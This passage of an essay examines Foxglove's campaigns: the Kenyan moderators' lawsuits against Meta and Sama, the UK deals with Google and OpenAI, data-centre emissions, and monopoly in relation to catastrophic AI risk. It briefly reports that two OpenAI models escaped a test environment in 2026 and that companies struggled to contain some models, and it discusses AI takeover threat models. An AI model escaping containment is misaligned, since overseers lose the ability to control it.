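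Motaung sued Meta and Sama in May 2022, alleging forced labour, human trafficking and union-busting. He wants compensation, the same healthcare and pay scale for outsourced moderators as for Meta's employees, and an independent human rights audit of Sama's Nairobi office. Sama called the allegations inaccurate. Meta replied that it had never employed him and that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction because it wasn't registered in the country.

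In early 2023 Meta moved its moderation work from Sama to another contractor, Majorel. Dark and Bracy write that about 260 of Motaung's former colleagues lost their jobs in a "sham redundancy" and were then blacklisted when they applied to Majorel. More than 180 of them sued that March, also with Foxglove's support.

According to Nothias's (2026) overview of the Kenyan lawsuits against Meta, a judge ordered a halt to the redundancies in June 2023 and told Meta to provide psychiatric care. The court held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they did their work on Meta's software. Dark and Bracy called the interim ruling a major victory. It protected the workers while the case continued but left the final decision for trial.

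Meta and the moderators tried mediation that August, but it failed. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of using it to buy time. In December 2023 the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. Dark still told Reuters, in a report The Star published as *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023), that the moderators had "prevailed on every substantive point so far". Her optimism about the right to sue proved justified in September 2024, when the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's attempt to stop the two cases.

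The court has since combined the cases. In April 2026 it ordered a Meta director, Laura O'Hanlon, to be cross-examined on her written evidence, according to Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The moderators say she wrongly denied that Meta was involved in hiring and firing. The judge also refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended claim. Almost four years after Motaung first sued, the parties were still waiting for a main hearing date.

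Thirty other former Sama workers have brought a case that concerns AI more directly. Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports that they reviewed and labelled material, including recordings from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, to train the company's AI. One worker says everything on his screen on the first day was sexual, which nobody had mentioned when he took the job. A different lawyer, Lawrence Kiptanui, represents this group. Their allegations are recent and no court has tested them.

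### Evidence about the moderators' conditions

More than 140 of the moderators suing have diagnoses of severe PTSD or other mental disorders, according to the Washington Examiner's *At least 140 Kenyans sue Meta over practices that caused ‘severe PTSD’*. This is some evidence for their complaints about their health, but it can't show how common such conditions are among moderators in general, because people who sue are more likely to be ill than those who don't.

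The complaint that recruiters misled workers is easier to check, because employers keep contracts. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, helped five moderators in Kenya and Nigeria seek theirs. The moderators, who were also co-authors, used European data protection law to demand the files their former employers held on them. Three applied to Teleperformance, which had taken over Majorel, and two to Sama. They began in November 2024 and had to follow up repeatedly over the next few months. Four received contracts or appointment letters.

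One Teleperformance moderator was listed in the paperwork as a Swahili customer service representative. A Sama document describing another worker's duties did not contain the words "content moderation" or any warning about traumatic material. The Sama workers also got copies of confidentiality agreements they had not received when they were hired. These covered information about employees and the company's operations, and remained in force for five years after a worker left. Such terms could stop colleagues from comparing their hours and targets, which they would need to do to organise a union.

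Five people who had already spoken publicly about their work can't represent the whole industry. The documents are still valuable because they came from the companies and closely match Motaung's complaint about misleading recruitment. They don't prove his claim of human trafficking, which the court has yet to decide.

*Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German government's development agency, GIZ, found similar problems in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Based on interviews and consultations, it describes anxiety, depression and insomnia among moderators, very little specialist psychological support, and confidentiality agreements that keep people from reporting harm. It also covers workers who label data and check the output of AI models, so these conditions are part of how companies build the technology that the safety debate is about.

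### Why Dark wants moderators to organise

Dark told the European AI Fund that when she, Cori Crider and Rosa Curling founded Foxglove, they saw support for technology workers as "a major strategic check" on platforms' power. She didn't explain the idea at length, but her article with Bracy suggests how it might work. Without moderators, platforms would fill with violence and hate, so moderators who acted together could pressure a company that ignores fines and bad publicity.

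Moderators also know things that the public doesn't, such as which posts a company leaves up and whether anyone on the team can read the language those posts are written in. That's one reason Dark objects so strongly to confidentiality agreements, which she said are meant to stop moderators from talking about their work, even to their families. Employees can be just as important in AI safety. For example, insiders told Axios about the models that Anthropic and OpenAI had struggled to contain.

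But moderators are in a much weaker position than AI researchers, because companies can replace them cheaply or move the work. Motaung's former colleagues helped found the African Content Moderators' Union in 2023, after losing their jobs at Sama. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 more redundancies in Nairobi when Meta ended another contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Tighanimine and colleagues found that Sama had renewed one moderator's contract for just one week. It is hard for moderators to build a union when they may lose their jobs within weeks.

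The argument over who employs the moderators therefore matters for organising as well as for compensation. If Meta can end a contract and owe the workers nothing, a union at Sama has little to bargain with. Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that in November 2026 the Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

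### Lawsuits and irreversible harm

A lawsuit usually begins after someone has been injured, which is a serious drawback when the injury cannot be undone. Another case that Foxglove supports in Kenya shows this. Abrham Meareg's father, a chemistry professor in Ethiopia, died in November 2021 when gunmen shot him outside his home. Three weeks earlier, during the country's civil war, Facebook users had begun posting attacks on him as a Tigrayan. Meareg and two other petitioners sued Meta in December 2022, alleging that its algorithms had amplified hateful posts.

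They want Meta to compensate victims, limit the spread of such posts, and hire enough moderators who understand the languages and the conflict. The last two changes might save lives. But almost four years later, after the truce in Tigray had collapsed, Gathimba (2026) reported in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the parties were still arguing about whether the petitioners could add new evidence.

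Litigation is even less suited to existential risk. Nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, and no company could pay for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit can't deter companies from risking it. Even for a lesser disaster, a court may act too late. Motaung and Meta spent more than two years arguing over whether Kenyan courts could hear his case, while AI companies release new models every few months.

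Foxglove's cases suggest ways to use the law earlier. In the visa case, it argued that the Home Office had not carried out a data protection impact assessment, which requires an organisation to examine a system's risks before using it. A claimant can enforce such a duty without waiting for the worst outcome. Courts can also step in before a trial, as the Kenyan judge did when halting the moderators' redundancies.

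Precedents can prevent harm too. After the Court of Appeal's 2024 decision, foreign technology companies can no longer assume that using a local contractor will keep them out of Kenya's courts. They therefore have a reason to check the contractor's working conditions before anyone gets hurt, although they might send the work to another country instead.

These methods work best when lawmakers have already decided what a company or ministry must do. British law already covered discrimination and data protection when JCWI challenged the visa tool, and Kenya's constitution already protected the right to join a union when Sama fired Motaung. A court has much less basis for a ruling if no law limits the risk of catastrophe an AI developer may take. Even so, Techweez, which published Ngugi's article, also reported in November 2026 that four nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and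 SpaceXAI to freeze the development of advanced AI. If their case rests on a future catastrophe, they will have to convince a judge that the catastrophe is likely enough to justify stopping the companies now, which neither JCWI nor Motaung had to do.

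## Technology companies' deals with the British government and their data centres

In July 2025 the British government made agreements with Google Cloud and OpenAI. Google and OpenAI both build frontier AI, so Martha Dark was now criticising two of the companies that most worry AI safety campaigners. She objected on different grounds from theirs, asking who would get hold of public data and whether ministers could still confront companies they had come to rely on.

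### Free help from Google

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the Google Cloud agreement on 9 July. According to the UK government's *New Google partnership will help rid taxpayer of ‘ball and chain’ legacy*, the company would help public bodies replace old computer systems and aim to train up to 100,000 civil servants by 2030. Google DeepMind would work with the government's technical experts. Kyle said hundreds of public bodies had been negotiating separately with large technology companies, and he could get better terms by negotiating for all of them.

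The Google deal involved no payment, so the government held no public tender. DESIblitz reported that Dark asked how ministers could hold American technology giants to "any kind of serious account" after giving Google "the keys to the data kingdom". The technology department replied that Google had no permission to use government data to train AI models or for other purposes.

The Stack, a technology news site, questioned the department and concluded that the claim of a data handover appeared unfounded. A spokesperson said the agreement included no specific commercial deal, and that any later contract would have to follow procurement law.

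Dark's talk of "keys" was therefore an exaggeration, but her question about accountability doesn't depend on who can use the data. If a ministry's daily work runs on one company's servers, officials have to consider the cost of moving before they challenge that company. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned more cautiously that deals that look like good value today "risk lock-in tomorrow".

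Google was a very small supplier at the time, though. The Stack found that Google had won £1 million of work under one government purchasing scheme, while Amazon's cloud business had won £365 million. A government that fears lock-in has good reason to bring in a competitor to Amazon, even if it only gains a choice between American companies.

Google Cloud (2025) announced a contract with the Ministry of Defence in September 2025. In a December answer published by Parallel Parliament as *Ministry of Defence* (2025), a minister described the partnership as "at an early stage" but also spoke of "introducing Google as a major supplier". The ministry might have awarded the contract even without the earlier free agreement.

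### The Palantir precedent

Palantir, one of the companies in the 2020 NHS datastore dispute, initially provided its services to the government for £1 under an emergency arrangement. In 2023 it won a £330 million contract to build a single data platform for the NHS. Foxglove had already seen this happen, which helps explain why Dark distrusts free offers from technology companies.

The Stack points out that Palantir won the 2023 contract in a competition. But a company that has already worked with a customer's data and staff has an advantage over its rivals, and £1 is a low price for that advantage.

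In June 2026 Foxglove said the NHS had admitted that its published data did not support claims about the platform's benefits, and called for Palantir to be removed from the health service. A government can still end such a contract, but the NHS would then have to replace a system its staff already use.

### What the OpenAI agreement contains

Kyle signed the second agreement with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 21 July. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) covers the use of AI in public services and business, including justice, defence and education. It also provides for OpenAI to share technical information about its models and to explore investing in "AI Growth Zones", areas the government has set aside for data centres. The agreement is voluntary and has no legal force.

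In Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal*, Dark said the government had a "treasure trove of public data" that would be enormously valuable to OpenAI for training the next version of ChatGPT. She accused Kyle of putting "the big tech fox in charge of the henhouse" on British sovereignty. The technology department replied that the partnership gave OpenAI no access to government datasets, and that any future decision would go through the usual processes.

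The agreement's text supports the department, since no clause gives OpenAI any data, though it doesn't rule out later access. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, called the agreement "very thin on detail" and asked for assurances about which public data OpenAI could use for training. Dark was right that the data would be valuable, but she had no evidence that ministers had agreed to hand it over.

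Seven months later, the technology department had run no trials under the agreement, according to its response to a freedom of information request, which Lagonsin (2026) reported in *UK OpenAI deal yields no trials after seven months*. The request came from Valliance, a consultancy that makes its money from AI adoption and wants the government to move faster.

Stargate UK, a separate project announced in September 2025, was supposed to bring OpenAI data centres to Britain. OpenAI shelved it in April 2026, citing regulation and energy costs. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* that the company had apparently not visited a key site before the project was announced.

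Dark had also called the government "credulous" about technology companies' sales pitches. That criticism has held up better than her warning about the fox and the henhouse, since OpenAI took over little of the British state through this agreement and ministers got publicity for plans that produced very little.

### Safety work in the same agreement

The memorandum also provides for closer cooperation between OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. They may share information about new capabilities and risks, conduct joint safety research and work on safeguards.

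Kirkwood (2025), a competition policy researcher, also objected to this part in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership*. She wrote that it would direct attention towards "bogus debates about existential risk" and away from climate damage and automated decision-making. She quotes Dark in the same article, but the remark about existential risk is Kirkwood's own. It combines the distraction claim with the dismissal claim. Kirkwood also takes a narrow view of what the institute might learn, because a government that wants to use chatbots in schools or courts needs to know how they fail.

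Dark's question about accountability is a better challenge to the safety clause. The institute can test OpenAI's unreleased models only with OpenAI's permission, which the company could withdraw if it disliked the findings. Officials might then soften a report to keep their access. A legal right to test the models would remove much of that pressure, and would suit people who worry about corporate power as well as those who worry about extinction.

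In October 2026, Koopman (2026) reported concern that the chipmaker Nvidia's investment in British AI safety research could deepen the country's dependence on American technology (*Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*).

### The data-centre letter

Dark was campaigning on data centres before either agreement. In 2024 the government planned to let ministers, instead of local councils, make the final decision on large data centres. According to Foxglove's *New UK data centres could have a devastating impact on our environment* (2024), more than 1,500 supporters joined Foxglove in raising concerns about energy, water and local democracy, and Dark wrote a submission to the consultation.

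On 23 October 2025, Dark and the heads of two environmental organisations signed a letter to the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, asking whether the government's forthcoming plan for cutting emissions would include those from data centres (Dark, Graham and O'Leary, 2025, *Data centres and the Carbon Budget Delivery Plan*). Their main example was a site at Elsham in Lincolnshire, which would use up to 1.1 gigawatts of power and emit 850,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. They compared the emissions of planned data centres to those of Birmingham or Edinburgh airport, and said developers were planning more than 100 data centres.

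The Elsham figure came from the developer's planning documents. Foxglove and the charity Global Action Plan had used the same method for a report earlier that month, adding up developers' estimates for ten of the largest proposals. Global Action Plan's *Big Tech Data Centres* (2025) gives the total as 2,745,538 tonnes a year, nearly as much as Britain saves annually from the switch to electric cars. Developers' estimates were a cautious choice of source, because developers who want planning permission have little reason to exaggerate their emissions. The total assumes that the developers build all ten sites.

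Elsham's emissions would depend heavily on how its electricity is generated. If the site ran at full power all year, it would use about 9.6 billion kilowatt-hours, and the developer's figure would equal roughly 88 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Computer Weekly reports that the government is aiming for 50 grams by 2030, and that electricity from gas produces about ten times as much carbon as electricity from clean sources. Elsham would therefore emit about 480,000 tonnes a year if the government met its target, but about 4.8 million if the site ran entirely on gas.

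Miliband is not known to have replied to Dark directly. In February 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that the government's modelling for a later carbon budget covered data centres through its broader economic projections. He also promised, in *Letter from the Secretary of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2026), to test several scenarios for electricity demand.

That is reassuring only if the estimates behind it are sound, and the government's had been poor. Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher* reports that government analysts had concluded data-centre emissions would be negligible. Computer Weekly calculates that officials later raised their estimate about a hundredfold. Carbon Brief thinks even the higher estimate could be too low if data centres use much gas power, but Foxglove was involved in publishing Carbon Brief's figures, so the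 two organisations aren't fully independent sources.

### Foxglove's data-centre campaign in 2026

Foxglove and Global Action Plan got a clearer result from their court challenge to a data centre at Woodlands Park. Ministers had approved it over Buckinghamshire Council's refusal, and their decision letter contained just one paragraph on the data centre's power use and environmental impact. In January 2026 the government admitted a "serious logical error" and accepted that the court should quash the approval, as Foxglove (2026) announced.

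By the summer Foxglove was concentrating on developers who planned to build their own gas power stations. It calculated that two sites, Wapseys Wood in Buckinghamshire and Quest Park in Bedfordshire, would together emit more than 4.5 million tonnes a year. Midlane (2026), in *Two UK Datacentres Will ‘Produce More Emissions Than ExxonMobil’*, compares this with the 3.9 million tonnes ExxonMobil emitted in Britain in 2023. The ExxonMobil figure covers the company's own operations and leaves out the fuel its customers burn.

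Developers are turning to private gas power stations partly because they can't get a grid connection. Foxglove's *Andy Burnham*, a petition to the prime minister who succeeded Keir Starmer in 2026, puts the queue at about 315 data centres. Their developers have asked for a total of 73 gigawatts, almost twice the country's peak winter demand, though many of the data centres may never get built.

Rosa Curling, Dark's co-executive director, set out Foxglove's demands in a statement on its website on 28 August. She said the government should approve a very large data centre only if its developer also built enough renewable energy and storage to power it completely, and promised not to drain local water supplies. She added that any action to "pause or slow down this construction frenzy" would be positive. In October, Dark discussed Foxglove's legal challenges in *Taking Data Centers to Court*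 (2026), an interview on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us.

Some safety campaigners would also welcome slower construction, because developers need a lot of computing power to train frontier models. But Curling's conditions concern energy and water, so a company could meet them with wind farms and batteries, then use the data centre to train a model that nobody knew how to control.

### Is monopoly the root cause?

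In July 2026 the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and other organisations wrote to Burnham about technology monopolies. They called the power of a few companies "a root cause" of lost tax revenue, weak growth and obstacles to climate action. They wanted tougher competition enforcement, binding conditions on data centres and an end to Palantir's NHS contract.

Foxglove did not sign the letter, although Global Action Plan and Open Rights Group did. Foxglove shares several of the letter's aims, so this probably doesn't mean much. In 2023, Cori Crider blamed monopoly for online harms. Foxglove's *The AI power grab nobody voted for* (2026) describes a pattern of "costs paid by communities, benefits received by private companies" wherever developers build giant data centres.

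Besides the problems Crider described, such as fines too small to matter, governments may hesitate to regulate large companies whose investment they want. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, gives the example of Britain's 2% tax on the revenue that large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries with such taxes, and Burnham's government has said it is willing to discuss Britain's. Competition policy can't do much about this pressure, because it comes from another government.

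Monopoly is also a poor explanation for some of the harms Foxglove has fought. The Home Office ran the visa-streaming tool itself and would have had the same incentives in a competitive software market. A gas-fired data centre produces the same emissions whether its owner is large or small. If regulators split one cloud company into three, the new companies might even build more data centres to compete for customers.

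The effect on safety would depend on how a regulator broke a company up. Separating Google's cloud business from its AI laboratory could make it easier for a ministry to change suppliers, without adding another frontier developer. Splitting the laboratory into two rivals might be dangerous. A developer with a nine-month lead can spend three months testing a model and still release it first, but one with a one-month lead would fall behind if it did the same. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan blame such competitive pressure for hasty deployment.

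Having fewer companies doesn't guarantee caution, however. If the government depends on one developer for defence and public services, it will struggle to order that developer to withdraw a dangerous model. Testing requirements that bind every developer would reduce the advantage of rushing, and competition law could then deal with prices and lock-in.

### Extreme power as a route to catastrophe

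Some researchers who work on catastrophic risk also worry about concentrated power. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe through several harms that make one another worse, such as disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and falling wages. Together, these could do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. He claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve attention alongside the danger of an AI takeover.

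Bales counts a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, which makes extreme concentration of power an existential risk. On that view, some of what Dark objects to, such as secret government algorithms and companies that officials can't control, could contribute to one, though she has never described them that way.

The two concerns differ in scale. A ministry can leave Google Cloud, at a price, and a court can quash planning permission, but Bales worries about a concentration of power that nobody could ever reverse. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI agents won't pursue ordinary goals by radically unexpected means. The escape of two OpenAI models from a test environment in 2026 makes that assumption harder to accept. If it is wrong, breaking up companies or moving public data to British servers would not address a large part of the danger.

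They also lead to different views of the state. British campaigners against technology monopolies often want "sovereignty", meaning less dependence on American companies. But a government with its own powerful AI could use it to watch or control its citizens, and the Home Office kept a secret list of suspect nationalities without Silicon Valley's help. Dark has criticised both governments and companies. A safety researcher who fears a permanent dictatorship would also want limits on both, but might accept having only a few closely supervised AI developers if more competition made it more likely that a developer would lose control of its models.
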